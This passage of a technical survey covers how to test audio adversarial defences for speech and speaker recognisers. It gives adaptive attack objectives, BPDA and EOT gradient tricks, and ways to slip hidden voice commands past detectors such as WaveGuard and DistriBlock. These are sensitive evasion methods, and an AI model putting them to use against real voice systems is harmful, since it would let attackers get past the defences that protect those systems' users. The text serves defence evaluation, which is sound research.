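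In a real office, all four attacks failed. With the loudspeaker 50 cm from the microphone, the word error rate was 94.8% for the plain attack with rooms and 97.4% for the psychoacoustic one with rooms, and no playback produced the exact target. At three metres, the rate for the plain attack with rooms rose to 99.0%. Ettenhofer and colleagues then narrowed the simulated echoes to a range that seemed to match the office. For the target "Please open the door", this lowered the rate to 74.8%, and 8.4% of playbacks succeeded. The simulated results therefore do not reliably show what an attacker could do in that room.

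The listening test was small. Each of 25 colleagues and friends judged two single clips per attack, so the 36% and 14% are about 18 and 7 judgements out of 50. Listeners called only 82% of the unaltered clips clean, so some reported noise where there was none. The answers also depended on the question. When listeners heard a psychoacoustic clip next to its original, 44% called the two identical, but when they had to say which was the original, 80% chose correctly.

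These four attacks differed in both success and audibility, so the study does not show how they would rank at equal audibility. Schwarzer and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison. They adjusted the limits of several attacks on a noise-removal program until each did at least as much damage as their own attack, then compared how the attacks sounded. Attacks limited only by a norm put energy at moments and frequencies where people notice it. One psychoacoustic version ignored the masking that a sound causes just before and after it, and needed a threshold 3.6 dB higher than the full method's to do the same damage. The comparison used only one recording and had no formal listening test, but testers could apply the same procedure to speech recognisers.

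### A larger budget presented as an adaptive attack

In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed an attack's budget and its design at the same time. To defend a detector of synthetic voices, they trained it on perturbations between 4 and 8 kHz. Their "adaptive" PGD attack put the whole perturbation below 4 kHz, where this training gave no direct protection. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is set to miss fakes and reject genuine recordings at the same rate.

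| Attack | Limit (ε) | Ordinary detector | Defended detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.19% | 0.53% |
| PGD | 0.002 | 11.42% | 3.81% |
| "adaptive" PGD | 0.005 | 22.10% | 7.93% |

The adaptive attack had 2.5 times the budget, a difference of about 8 dB. It multiplied the error rate by 1.9 for the ordinary detector and by 2.1 for the defended one. The ordinary detector had no defence to adapt to, so its errors must have risen because of the larger budget or because such detectors are generally weak below 4 kHz. Either cause could also explain most of the rise for the defended detector.

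Also running ordinary PGD at 0.005 and adaptive PGD at 0.002 would separate the effects. If ordinary PGD may change every frequency, it could in principle find any perturbation that the adaptive attack finds at the same budget, so confining the attack to low frequencies would help only by making the search easier. Because Cui and colleagues used the same budgets on both detectors, their results allow a fair comparison of the detectors, though not of the attacks.

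The limits apply to a spectrogram (a table of sound levels by time and frequency), not to the waveform. An ε of 0.005 here is therefore not comparable with an ε of 0.005 on a waveform, and we cannot tell from it how loud the altered recording would be.

### When may a defence claim success because attacks become audible?

A defence that cannot stop attacks may still be useful if it forces them to be loud enough for people to notice. Eisenhofer and colleagues make this claim for Dompteur, a version of the Kaldi recogniser that filters out sound people cannot hear. A setting called Φ raises the filter's threshold, in decibels, so higher values also remove some audible sound. The attacker knew the whole system, computed gradients through the filter and could add any amount of noise. For each of 50 recordings, the researchers kept the quietest successful attack from four step sizes.

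| System attacked | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental signal-to-noise ratio of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, without psychoacoustic hiding | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, with psychoacoustic hiding | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

Filtering at the normal hearing threshold (Φ = 0) stopped none of the attacks and made the noise only 2.4 dB louder than on Kaldi without hiding. Stronger settings had much more effect but made recognition of unaltered speech worse. At Φ = 14, the word error rate on this speech was 7.83%, compared with 5.55% for the best version without the filter.

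The paper's headline figure is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This is the difference between an average of 8.71 dB over 37 recordings and an average of −15.62 dB over two. The choice of step size may also explain part of the difference. Both successes at Φ = 12 came from the two largest step sizes, which also produced loud noise on undefended Kaldi. Without hiding, the average on undefended Kaldi fell from 5.8 dB at the smallest step size to −13.7 dB at the largest. A search that began with large steps and then reduced them might find quieter attacks on Dompteur. To show that a defence makes attacks audible, a test therefore needs an attack tuned to add as little noise as possible, since a poorly tuned one will be loud against any system.

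The comparison also needs listeners, because the signal-to-noise ratio can rank attacks wrongly, as it did in the 2023 study. Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online to rate clips from 0 to 100 against the original. Each set included a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately degraded clip, and the researchers excluded people who could not tell these two apart. The choice of clip explained about 77% of the variation in ratings. That figure overstates the effect of the defence because it includes the hidden original and the degraded clip, whose ratings would have differed anyway. But the researchers also favoured the attacker by picking recordings on which the attack at Φ = 12 was quietest.

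A listening test should include unaltered clips, to show how often people report noise that isn't there, and enough judgements to detect a real difference. Schwarzer and colleagues asked 15 audio specialists to match a clip to either the original or the attacked version. The specialists were right 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that the noise was inaudible. The researchers acknowledge that a less cautious statistical test might have found the difference significant.

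People may also hear the noise without suspecting an attack. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people listened to each of six altered recordings and tried to pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the recordings, only one or two people chose correctly, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the attacks sound like noise. On a poor telephone line, such noise might not worry anyone. Side-by-side ratings do not show whether a victim would become suspicious, because a victim has no original to compare and is not listening for an attack. A better test would play single clips in the intended setting and ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything they would act on.

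The claim also depends on someone listening. If a company's software transcribes uploaded recordings that nobody plays, an attacker can add loud noise without anyone hearing it, so testers have to judge the defence by how often attacks succeed at any volume.

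## How is an attack adapted to a defence that alters the sound?

Many defences round, filter or compress a recording, or add noise to it, before the model receives it. If a tester computes a perturbation on the undefended model and then sends the perturbed recording through such a defence, the attack may fail only because the defence has disrupted a finely tuned perturbation. An attacker who knew about the defence would tune the perturbation to survive it.

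Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, compared attacks that ignore a defence with attacks adapted to it. They tested 22 transformations as defences. Seven alter the waveform by rounding, adding noise, smoothing, downsampling or filtering, and seven apply compression formats. The other eight are versions of their own method, feature compression, which alters the features that the speaker recognition system computes from the sound.

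The seven attacks were PGD, its one-step version FGSM, two versions of Carlini-Wagner, Kenansville, and the query-based attacks FAKEBOB and SirenAttack. All were untargeted, and most could change each sample by no more than 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The attacked system distinguished between ten speakers and correctly identified the speaker in 99.8% of 1,000 clean recordings.

The table gives the percentage of recordings identified correctly when the attacks ignored the defence. The Carlini-Wagner version shown has no fixed noise limit, and its setting κ determines how far the wrong speaker's score must lead.

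| Transformation | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.8 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 19.8 |
| added noise | 89.2 | 77.8 | 81.2 | 89.1 | 78.5 | 95.4 |
| rounding | 86.8 | 61.2 | 67.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 | 91.3 |
| average smoothing | 98.1 | 0 | 0 | 96.8 | 0 | 47.5 |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4 | 0 | 0 | 87.6 | 0.4 | 71.1 |
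| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6 | 0 | 0 | 87.4 | 0 | 32.0 |
| feature compression (best version) | 94.0 | 16.3 | 20.8 | 91.4 | 42.0 | 85.5 |

Every defence looks excellent against Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, because this attack stops just past the boundary between two speakers and almost any disturbance undoes it. With κ = 50, the same attack made smoothing and MP3 almost useless. Running PGD for longer did not help against noise, rounding or feature compression, probably because the extra steps fitted the perturbation more closely to a model other than the one under attack. Under FAKEBOB, the systems with noise and rounding identified more speakers than on clean recordings, so this attack did not test those defences.

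### Putting the defence inside the optimisation

If g is the transformation, the adapted attack solves

maximise L(f(g(x + δ)), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ordinary PGD uses f(x + δ). The budget still limits the change to the original recording, but the attack now raises the loss of the whole defended system. To do so, it needs to know how a change in each sample affects the output of g, and the right technique depends on what g does.

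Filters and smoothing need only ordinary gradients, which standard software computes automatically. Average smoothing replaces each sample with the mean of the k samples centred on it:

g(x)ᵢ = (1/k) · (sum of the k samples centred on i).

If k is 3 and the perturbation alternates between +0.002 and −0.002, the mean of three neighbours is about 0.0007 in size, so smoothing removes two thirds of the perturbation. A perturbation that stays at +0.002 for many samples passes through unchanged. The attack can find slowly varying perturbations like this by following the gradient through the smoothing.

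Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, runs the real defence when computing the loss but replaces its gradient with that of a smooth substitute. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient is then

∇L ≈ ∇L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x + δ).

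Chen and colleagues rounded samples to the nearest multiple of 512 on the 16-bit scale. The budget of 0.002 is about 65 on that scale. A sample of 720 rounds to 512, and adding 10 makes no difference, but adding 49 brings it to 769, which rounds to 1,024. With BPDA, the attack behaves as if the rounding were absent, so if a higher value would increase the loss, it keeps raising the sample until it passes 768. The same approach can work for compression, as long as the decoded sound stays close to the original.

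Added noise leaves a usable gradient, but a different one each time. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which attackers also use to make a perturbation survive many rooms, averages the gradient over R random draws r₁ to r_R of the defence:

∇L ≈ (1/R) · Σ ∇L(f(g_rᵢ(x + δ)), y).

Suppose the true gradient at one audio sample is +1 and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each measurement of it. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is wrong 40% of the time with one draw. Averaging 16 draws reduces this to 16%, and averaging 100 reduces it to less than 1%.

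If the tester can run a defence, such as a speech codec, but can't differentiate it or find a substitute that resembles it, they can estimate the gradient from outputs alone, as FAKEBOB does. They use the same method but weight each random pattern uⱼ, added at a faint level σ, by the loss of the whole defended system, L(f(g(x + δ + σuⱼ)), y). With 50 patterns per step and 200 steps, the attack runs the defended system 10,000 times per recording, whereas a white-box attack would compute 200 gradients.

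An attack has to combine techniques when a defence presents several obstacles at once, as neural codecs and diffusion purifiers such as AudioPure may.

### Which of the 22 transformations survived?

Most of the transformations became ineffective once Chen and colleagues adapted the attacks. BPDA got past rounding, and EOT or a larger κ got past added noise and feature compression. BPDA with the identity function worked on some audio compression formats but not others. This was less expected, because in earlier work on images it had defeated all seven input transformations that researchers tried it on.

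Adapting the attack worked on AAC and MP3 with a variable bit rate, which spend more data on complex passages. Compared with the attack that ignored the compression, an adapted Carlini-Wagner attack lowered accuracy by 70.1 percentage points for AAC and 59.8 for MP3, with noise at most 4.1 dB louder. Adapting did not work well on the five formats with a constant bit rate. The adapted attack could still fool the system behind constant-rate AAC or MP3, but only with noise 18 to 20 dB louder than the unadapted attack had used. Carlini and Wagner had previously found a similar increase, about 15 dB, when they made examples that could fool a speech recogniser even after MP3 compression.

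Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the identity function being a poor substitute for constant-rate compression, which on average moved the waveform much further from the original, partly by shifting it in time. They suggest aligning the two waveforms first or finding a closer substitute. However, the constant-rate formats also ran at low bit rates (15 kilobits per second for AAC and 24 for MP3) and did more harm to clean recordings, so the type of bit rate may not be the cause. Comparing formats that alter the sound by the same amount would be fairer.

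These formats resist BPDA but are still not good defences. Plain PGD, which ignored the compression, reduced accuracy to zero with constant-rate MP3 and to under 3% with constant-rate AAC. An adapted attack with a bad gradient can be weaker than an unadapted one, so a tester should run both.

For attacks through queries, the order of the formats reversed. Adapting FAKEBOB, which only means sending its queries through the defence, made constant-rate AAC a much weaker defence but made the attack less successful against variable-rate AAC and MP3. The researchers think the changing bit rate makes the scores jump, which makes the estimated gradient unreliable. The table shows results for attacks of this kind. The SirenAttack rows use a limit of 0.02, ten times the usual one, because adapting SirenAttack at 0.002 did not help against these four defences.

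| Defence | Attack | Accuracy, attack ignores defence | Accuracy, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC, constant bit rate | FAKEBOB | 76.4% | 23.1% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | FAKEBOB | 71.1% | 54.2% |
| average smoothing | SirenAttack | 42.9% | 0% |
| downsampling | SirenAttack | 53.3% | 0% |
| low-pass filter | SirenAttack | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| band-pass filter | SirenAttack | 48.0% | 16.3% |

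Adapting an attack can be as simple as checking its results against the defended system. In a side experiment, the researchers used a hidden voice attack, which distorts speech until people hear only noise but the system still recognises the speaker. One version reverses the sound within short windows and stops as soon as the system accepts the result. When this version checked its results against the undefended system, 23.3% of its recordings also passed the system defended with constant-rate MP3. That share rose to 68.0% when it checked against the defended system instead.

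Added noise and feature compression withstood the adapted FAKEBOB and SirenAttack. This is weak evidence that the defences work, since white-box attacks with EOT succeeded against them. FAKEBOB used only 50 patterns per step, which may be too few for a randomised defence. Chen and colleagues suggest that NATTACK, a query-based attack that has broken randomised defences of image classifiers, might do better.

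### Feature compression with adversarial training

A speaker recogniser first divides speech into about 100 short frames per second and describes each with a list of numbers. Feature compression, or FeCo, sorts similar frames into clusters and replaces each cluster with its average. The best version has a fifth as many clusters as frames. The sorting starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result differs each time.

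Chen and colleagues combined FeCo and five other transformations with adversarial training on a second system, a neural network that distinguishes 251 speakers. They left out the compression formats because BPDA's gradients were not good enough for training. They adapted all the attacks in this experiment, using 50 draws for the random defences. The table gives accuracy on 2,887 recordings.

| Training and transformation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
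|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 99.06% | 0% | 0.35% |
| adversarial training | 95.67% | 53.83% | 85.63% |
| with rounding | 95.74% | 64.08% | 79.84% |
| with added noise | 95.57% | 59.22% | 94.69% |
| with average smoothing | 93.59% | 43.12% | 83.55% |
| with median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% | 76.38% |
| with downsampling | 95.32% | 44.06% | 79.91% |
| with FeCo | 97.81% | 85.50% | 98.08% |

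Smoothing and downsampling made the adversarially trained network about ten points worse under PGD. FeCo improved it by almost 32 points and also raised accuracy on clean recordings. The researchers say this is because random clustering gives the network more varied training data.

They then tried to strengthen the attack on 1,000 of the recordings. Accuracy with FeCo kept falling as they averaged over more draws, up to about 275, whereas 50 were enough for added noise. Smaller steps lowered it further, up to a point. At the strongest attack settings, accuracy was 60.62% with FeCo and 47.0% with adversarial training alone. The difference is the often-quoted gain of 13.62 points. This is less than half the gain measured with the original settings, though it was measured on fewer recordings.

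With FeCo, PGD also needed 27,500 runs of the model per recording (275 draws for each of 100 steps), compared with 100 runs without it. Carlini-Wagner could still succeed almost every time when κ was 25, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell to 15.6 dB.

### Three defences that their own authors attacked

Dompteur, the speech recogniser that removes sounds people cannot hear, shows how much adaptation can matter. Its filter multiplies each frequency component S by a mask M:

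M = 0 if S ≤ H + Φ, and 1 otherwise,

where H is the hearing threshold and Φ the extra strictness in decibels. Eisenhofer and colleagues first ran an existing psychoacoustic attack unchanged. It produced no adversarial examples at all, because the filter deletes exactly the sounds in which that attack hides its noise. For the adapted attack, they multiplied the gradient by the same mask, so that it changed only components that would reach the recogniser. This is the attack that never failed at Φ = 0.

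The other part of Dompteur is a band-pass filter that removes very low and very high frequencies. When this filter kept 300 to 7,000 Hz and the hearing filter was off, the adapted attack succeeded on 18 of 20 recordings, with an average segmental signal-to-noise ratio of 7.8 dB. Narrowing the band to 300 to 3,000 Hz reduced the successes to 11, but the ratio hardly changed, at 7.3 dB. The attack had moved its noise into the remaining frequencies.

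The masked gradient may still understate what an attacker can do at the stricter settings. It is zero for every component the filter removes, even those just below the threshold, which a slightly larger change would let through. Rounding causes the same problem. BPDA could treat the filter as the identity function so that the gradient reaches those components, but the published attack does not do this. Dompteur's best results, at Φ = 12 and above, would be more convincing if that variant had also failed.

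Sequential randomised smoothing, by Olivier and Raj, transcribes 16 noisy copies of a recording and combines the transcripts by a vote on each word. One version uses a recogniser trained on noisy speech, and another cleans each copy with a speech-enhancement filter. To adapt their attacks, Olivier and Raj averaged gradients over 16 draws of the noise and passed the gradient back through the filter unchanged.

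The table gives word error rates for DeepSpeech2 on 100 recordings under 50-step PGD. The full defence here is the version trained on noisy speech. The "training only" column is for the same kind of recogniser without added noise or voting.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Undefended | Training only | Full defence, plain PGD | Full defence, adapted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 dB | 63% | 46% | 29% | 34% |
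| 30 dB | 89% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| 25 dB | 100% | 83% | 54% | 60% |

Adapting the attack raised the error rate by five to seven points, far less than the defence had lowered it. Part of the defence's improvement cannot come from random gradients, because training on noisy speech helped even when the recogniser added no noise. The rest is less certain. Sixteen draws may be too few, since the attack on added noise in speaker recognition kept improving up to about 50. The adapted attack also raises the average loss of the noisy copies rather than targeting the vote itself.

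An adapted Carlini-Wagner attack brought the transcript to within a 6% word error rate of the target sentence, but it needed a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB, compared with 27 dB on the undefended recogniser. The defence therefore made targeted attacks much louder but did not prevent them. It also raised the word error rate on clean recordings from 8% to 14%.

A denoiser did much worse in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a neural network to turn adversarial recordings back into clean ones and placed it in front of a speech recogniser. Its training examples came from attacks on the recogniser alone. The denoiser is differentiable, so an attacker with full access can compute ordinary gradients through both networks. The researchers did this in all their tests,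 using targeted PGD on 100 recordings. The table gives word error rates against the correct transcript when each sample could change by up to 0.01.

| System | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| undefended | 63.63% | 97.81% |
| with denoiser | 40.61% | 94.05% |
| with denoiser retrained on adapted attacks | 10.29% | 25.40% |

The denoiser seemed to prevent about a third of the errors when the attack ran for seven steps, but it prevented almost none when the attack ran for 500. Even then, the attacker's chosen sentence was somewhat harder to produce with the denoiser than without it. An attack can therefore be fully adapted to a weak defence and still run for too few steps to expose it.

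Joshi and colleagues then retrained the denoiser on attacks computed through both networks, leaving the recogniser unchanged. The retrained denoiser resisted 500-step attacks far better, but it added about one percentage point of errors on clean speech. At a limit of 0.1, however, which makes the noise very noticeable, the word error rate was 82.84%.

### How far can self-designed attacks be trusted?

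Researchers who attack their own defence have a more impressive paper if the attack fails. This can bias the result even if they don't cheat, for example if they look for bugs when the attack does surprisingly badly on the undefended model but not when it does badly on the defended one.

An adaptive attack may also deal with one obstacle and overlook another. Chen and colleagues criticise a 2021 study of speaker-recognition defences for this. The study used BPDA against a generative purifier but, they argue, did not properly handle the randomness of a defence that adds noise, and so made that defence look robust. Chen and colleagues' own first test of FeCo had a milder form of the problem: it used the right technique, EOT, but with too few draws and too large a step.

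Authors know their own defence best. They have the trained model, they know which steps are random or have no gradient, and they can compute through parts that an outsider would first have to rebuild. Eisenhofer and colleagues, for example, knew exactly which sounds their filter removes, and they chose recordings and a target sentence that were easy to attack. Some authors also publish results showing that their defence fails. Joshi and colleagues did this with their first denoiser, though they proposed a better version in the same paper.

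But an attack designed around how a defence works can be weaker than a general one. Chen and colleagues designed an attack specifically for FeCo that repeats every frame about five times, so that FeCo's clustering should return the original sequence. The clustering returned almost the same frames but in a different order, and the attack was weaker than a carefully tuned EOT attack, which needs no knowledge of the clustering.

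An attack that researchers design against their own defence is good evidence that they have dealt with the obstacles they know about, but weaker evidence that nobody could design a stronger attack. Confidence in the defence should rise if outsiders have also tried and failed to break it. SpeakerGuard, the platform that Chen and colleagues built for their experiments, makes such attempts easier because its code and adversarial recordings are public. The code is more useful for testing a new defence, since the recordings were adapted to earlier defences.

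## How is an attack adapted to a defence that detects attacks?

A detector scores how suspicious each recording looks instead of trying to correct the transcript. The system rejects a recording if its score passes a threshold. An attacker who wants a voice assistant to obey a hidden command therefore needs a single perturbation that makes the recogniser output the command and keeps the score within the range of ordinary speech.

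To pursue both goals, the attacker adds a term for the detector to the usual objective:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c₁ · L(f(x + δ), t) + c₂ · S(x + δ),

where t is the target sentence, S is the detector's score, and c₁ and c₂ are weights. If c₂ is too low, the search finds recordings that the detector catches. If it is too high, the search finds recordings that look normal but don't produce the command. Many detectors compute S by counting the differences between two transcripts, and such a count has no useful gradient. The attacker can get round this by pushing both transcripts towards the target, because identical transcripts have no differences to count.

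Testers should count an attack as successful only if the same recording both produces the command and escapes detection. If 90 of 100 recordings produce the command and 90 escape detection, as few as 80 might do both.

### What a detection score measures

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the share of ordinary recordings wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector usually rates the attacked recording as less suspicious than the ordinary one.

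An AUC of 0.99 against a fixed set of attacks is evidence that the detector can separate those attacks from the ordinary recordings in the test. This matters to a company that expects attackers to use published code without knowing about the detector. It is no evidence about an attacker who includes S in the objective, because nobody made the test recordings to keep S low. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-tests published defences, treats results against unaware attackers as a sanity check that belongs in an appendix.

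The AUC also covers every threshold, including ones that no service could use. Suppose one recording in 10,000 is an attack and the threshold flags 1% of ordinary speech. Out of a million recordings, the detector would flag about 10,000 ordinary ones and at most 100 attacks. A useful report therefore also gives the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate that the service could tolerate.

### WaveGuard compares transcripts before and after a transformation

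The detector in *WaveGuard* transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation g. It flags the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a set share of their characters. The idea is that a small disturbance changes the transcript of an adversarial example far more than that of ordinary speech.

The researchers tried five transformations. Three are simple: downsampling, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and filtering out very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion keeps only the sound level in 80 frequency bands spaced to match human hearing, then estimates a waveform from them. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond window by the settings of a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then feeds random noise through this filter to recreate the speech.

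All five detectors had an AUC of at least 0.99 against ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples. Their AUC was slightly lower, at 0.91 to 0.97, against a single noise pattern that garbles any recording, probably because garbled speech resembles the original more than an unrelated command does.

For the adaptive attack, the researchers replaced the detector's score with a second transcription loss:

minimise c · ‖δ‖² + c₁ · L(f(x + δ), t) + c₂ · L(f(g(x + δ)), t), with no sample changing by more than ε.

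They set both c₁ and c₂ to 1, ran 5,000 steps on each of 100 recordings, and tightened the limit by a fifth whenever both transcripts matched the target exactly. They used BPDA with the identity function for rounding and filtering, and wrote versions of the other three transformations with real gradients. The table gives noise levels on the 16-bit scale. The same procedure always succeeded on undefended DeepSpeech, with noise that peaked at 81 on average.

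| Transformation | Starting limit (ε) | Average peak of noise | Exact target before transformation | Exact target after transformation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| downsampling | 500 | 342 | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| rounding | 500 | 215 | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| filtering | 500 | 92 | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
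| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

The three simple transformations failed at the lowest limit, and evading the filter took noise only about 1 dB louder than attacking the undefended recogniser did. Evading Mel inversion or LPC took noise roughly 30 dB louder than attacking the undefended recogniser, which anyone listening would hear.

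Quieter attacks than those reported may be able to evade these two defences. At a limit of 500, the attack on Mel inversion produced the target before transformation in only 34% of cases, although a peak of 81 was enough when the attack ignored the detector. The two loss terms evidently conflicted, and the researchers do not report trying other weights. The attack also lowered its limit only after two exact matches, whereas the detector for Mel inversion tolerated a difference of about a third of the characters. An attack that accepted differences within that tolerance could probably be quieter.

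An AUC of 0.11 means that rounding usually changed the transcripts of attacked recordings less than those of real speech. A defender could therefore flag recordings whose transcripts change too little, but the attacker could respond by aiming for a typical amount of change.

A tester who had run only the two weaker attacks in the paper's appendices would have concluded that no amount of noise could defeat LPC, but an adaptive attack with a proper gradient defeated it with an average peak of 2,167. When the adaptive attack used the identity function as its gradient, it never evaded the detector, even at a limit of 16,000, where the noise peaked above the speech. Examples computed on the undefended recogniser also failed when the researchers amplified the noise to a peak of 8,000, and the detector's AUC was 0.99.

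### Did the CAPTCHA researchers defeat WaveGuard?

In their 2023 paper on audio CAPTCHAs, Abdullah and colleagues report that their method, Yeehaw Junction, breaks WaveGuard with a 99% success rate. The method clips the strongest frequency components of a recording and adds random noise, so that people can still understand the speech but recognisers output nothing.

To test it, the researchers altered 1,000 recordings of words, digits and letters until a recogniser that used WaveGuard's transformations returned an empty transcript. The recogniser still output some text for 17.1% of recordings with rounding, 1% with filtering, and less than 1% with each of the other three transformations. A program must get all six characters right to solve a six-character CAPTCHA, so even with rounding its chance would be about 0.171⁶, or 0.0025%, if the characters are independent.

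These figures show whether a program can use the transformations to recover the words, which is what matters for a CAPTCHA. Abdullah and colleagues describe this as WaveGuard's purpose, but *WaveGuard* states that its goal is to flag adversarial recordings, and treats recovering the original words as a separate experiment. Abdullah and colleagues did not report how many of their recordings the detector would have flagged.

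Whether WaveGuard would detect the attack depends on the transcript of the untransformed recording, which isn't reported. If the recogniser outputs nothing for that recording too, the two transcripts agree and WaveGuard would miss the attack. If it outputs some text, the difference is large and WaveGuard would flag it. The method may therefore evade detection as well, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It also provides no evidence about hidden commands, since an empty transcript contains no command.

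WaveGuard's own designers broke it as a detector for all five transformations, though Mel inversion and LPC required loud noise. Abdullah and colleagues later believed they were the first to break WaveGuard.

### Temporal dependency and a faulty adaptive attack

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector that needs no transformation. It transcribes the first part of a recording, such as the first half, and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. In one example, the full recording gave "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half gave "then good bye said the raps". After an attack, the full recording gave "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half gave "he goes cancer". The detector's AUC was about 0.93 against ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples.

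The researchers also tried to evade their detector. Perturbing only the first part of the recording succeeded in 2% of cases, and attacking the two parts separately before joining them failed. Their best attack lowered the loss on the whole recording and on its first part together. It reduced the detector's AUC to 0.61 when the attacker and the detector both cut the recording in half, but the AUC was 0.96 when the detector cut it at two thirds instead. When the detector used a random cut for each recording, the AUC was 0.89, or 0.79 if the attacker had prepared for three different cuts. The researchers concluded that a random cut made the detector robust.

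The re-test in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* started from the attack's failures in these results. The attack had no limit on noise, so it should always have succeeded eventually, if only by drowning out the speech, and its failures suggested a fault in the search.

The new attack used almost the same objective:

minimise L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_first), t_first),

where x′ is the altered recording and x′_first its first part. The choice of t_first is important. If the attack pushes the first part towards the current transcript of the whole recording, the two terms conflict, because that transcript is still changing and may be wrong. The new attack instead used the beginning of the final target, cut to the length of the text that the recogniser currently produced for the first part. It had to succeed with cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% simultaneously, and the resulting examples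 also worked for cuts in between.

Every example produced the target and fooled the detector, including the version with random cuts. The median peak of the noise rose from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, an increase of 1 dB. The code for the original adaptive attack was not public, so the re-test could not establish what had gone wrong with that attack.

Two other attacks from 2020 tried to preserve temporal dependency less directly. *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, by Zhang, Yan and colleagues, limited the change to each sample to 20% of its original value. This keeps silences almost silent and makes the noise follow the shape of the speech. The detector's AUC was 0.52 when it cut recordings in half and 0.77 when it cut them at two thirds. The paper compares the 0.52 with 0.93 for the ordinary attack, but the 0.93 matches what Yang and colleagues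 had obtained on DeepSpeech. Zhang and colleagues attacked a different recogniser, a convolutional network called Wav2letter+, which may explain part of the difference.

Liu and Ditzler, in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, added a term that penalises the influence of the memory in DeepSpeech's LSTM layers and rewards the influence of the current sound. The transcript of one part then depends less on the rest of the recording. With the medical-appointment target, DeepSpeech transcribed half of a recording made this way as "helo google please cancel m", and half of an ordinary adversarial example as "strage inlee".

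This lowered the detector's AUC from 0.94 to 0.66 but made the noise about 15 dB louder. The attack that directly optimised for matching transcripts evaded the detector completely and made the noise 1 dB louder. A tester should therefore try putting the detector's own criterion in the attack's objective before designing a substitute.

### DistriBlock measures the recogniser's uncertainty

At each moment, a recogniser gives a probability to every possible piece of text. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, expected attacks to make these probabilities less decisive. One of their measures is the entropy,

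H = −Σ p · log p,

which is zero when the recogniser gives one piece of text a probability of 1 and highest when all pieces are equally likely. Their simplest detector averages such a measure over the recording and flags values that are unusual for ordinary speech.

Across seven recognisers in four languages, this detector had an average AUC of 0.99 against targeted Carlini-Wagner and psychoacoustic examples. Against untargeted attacks, its average was 0.87 for PGD and 0.60 for a genetic attack. For these untargeted attacks, the researchers often could not find a threshold that flagged at most 1% of ordinary recordings while catching at least half of the attacks, and the detector flagged 49% of ordinary recordings on average. A high score against targeted attacks therefore doesn't imply a high score against untargeted ones, even when neither attacker knows about the detector.

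The adaptive attack minimises

(1 − α) · (ordinary objective) + α · |S(x + δ) − average S for ordinary speech|,

with α = 0.3. Aiming for the average prevents the recording from looking suspiciously normal. Starting from examples that already fooled the recogniser, the researchers ran another 1,000 steps. On an even mix of ordinary and attacked recordings, the detector's accuracy fell to 45%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. But the noise became much louder. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which averages over short stretches of the recording, fell from between 15 and 32 dB to between −12 and 4 dB.

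The researchers proposed detecting these noisy examples by filtering each recording and comparing the transcripts before and after, much as WaveGuard does. This method classified 92% of recordings correctly. But they had computed the attacks without the filter, so the 92% again measures accuracy only against attackers who don't know about the defence. An attacker could add the filtered transcript to the objective. In WaveGuard's case, this was enough to defeat a different filter with very little extra noise.

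### Precision-Varying Prediction

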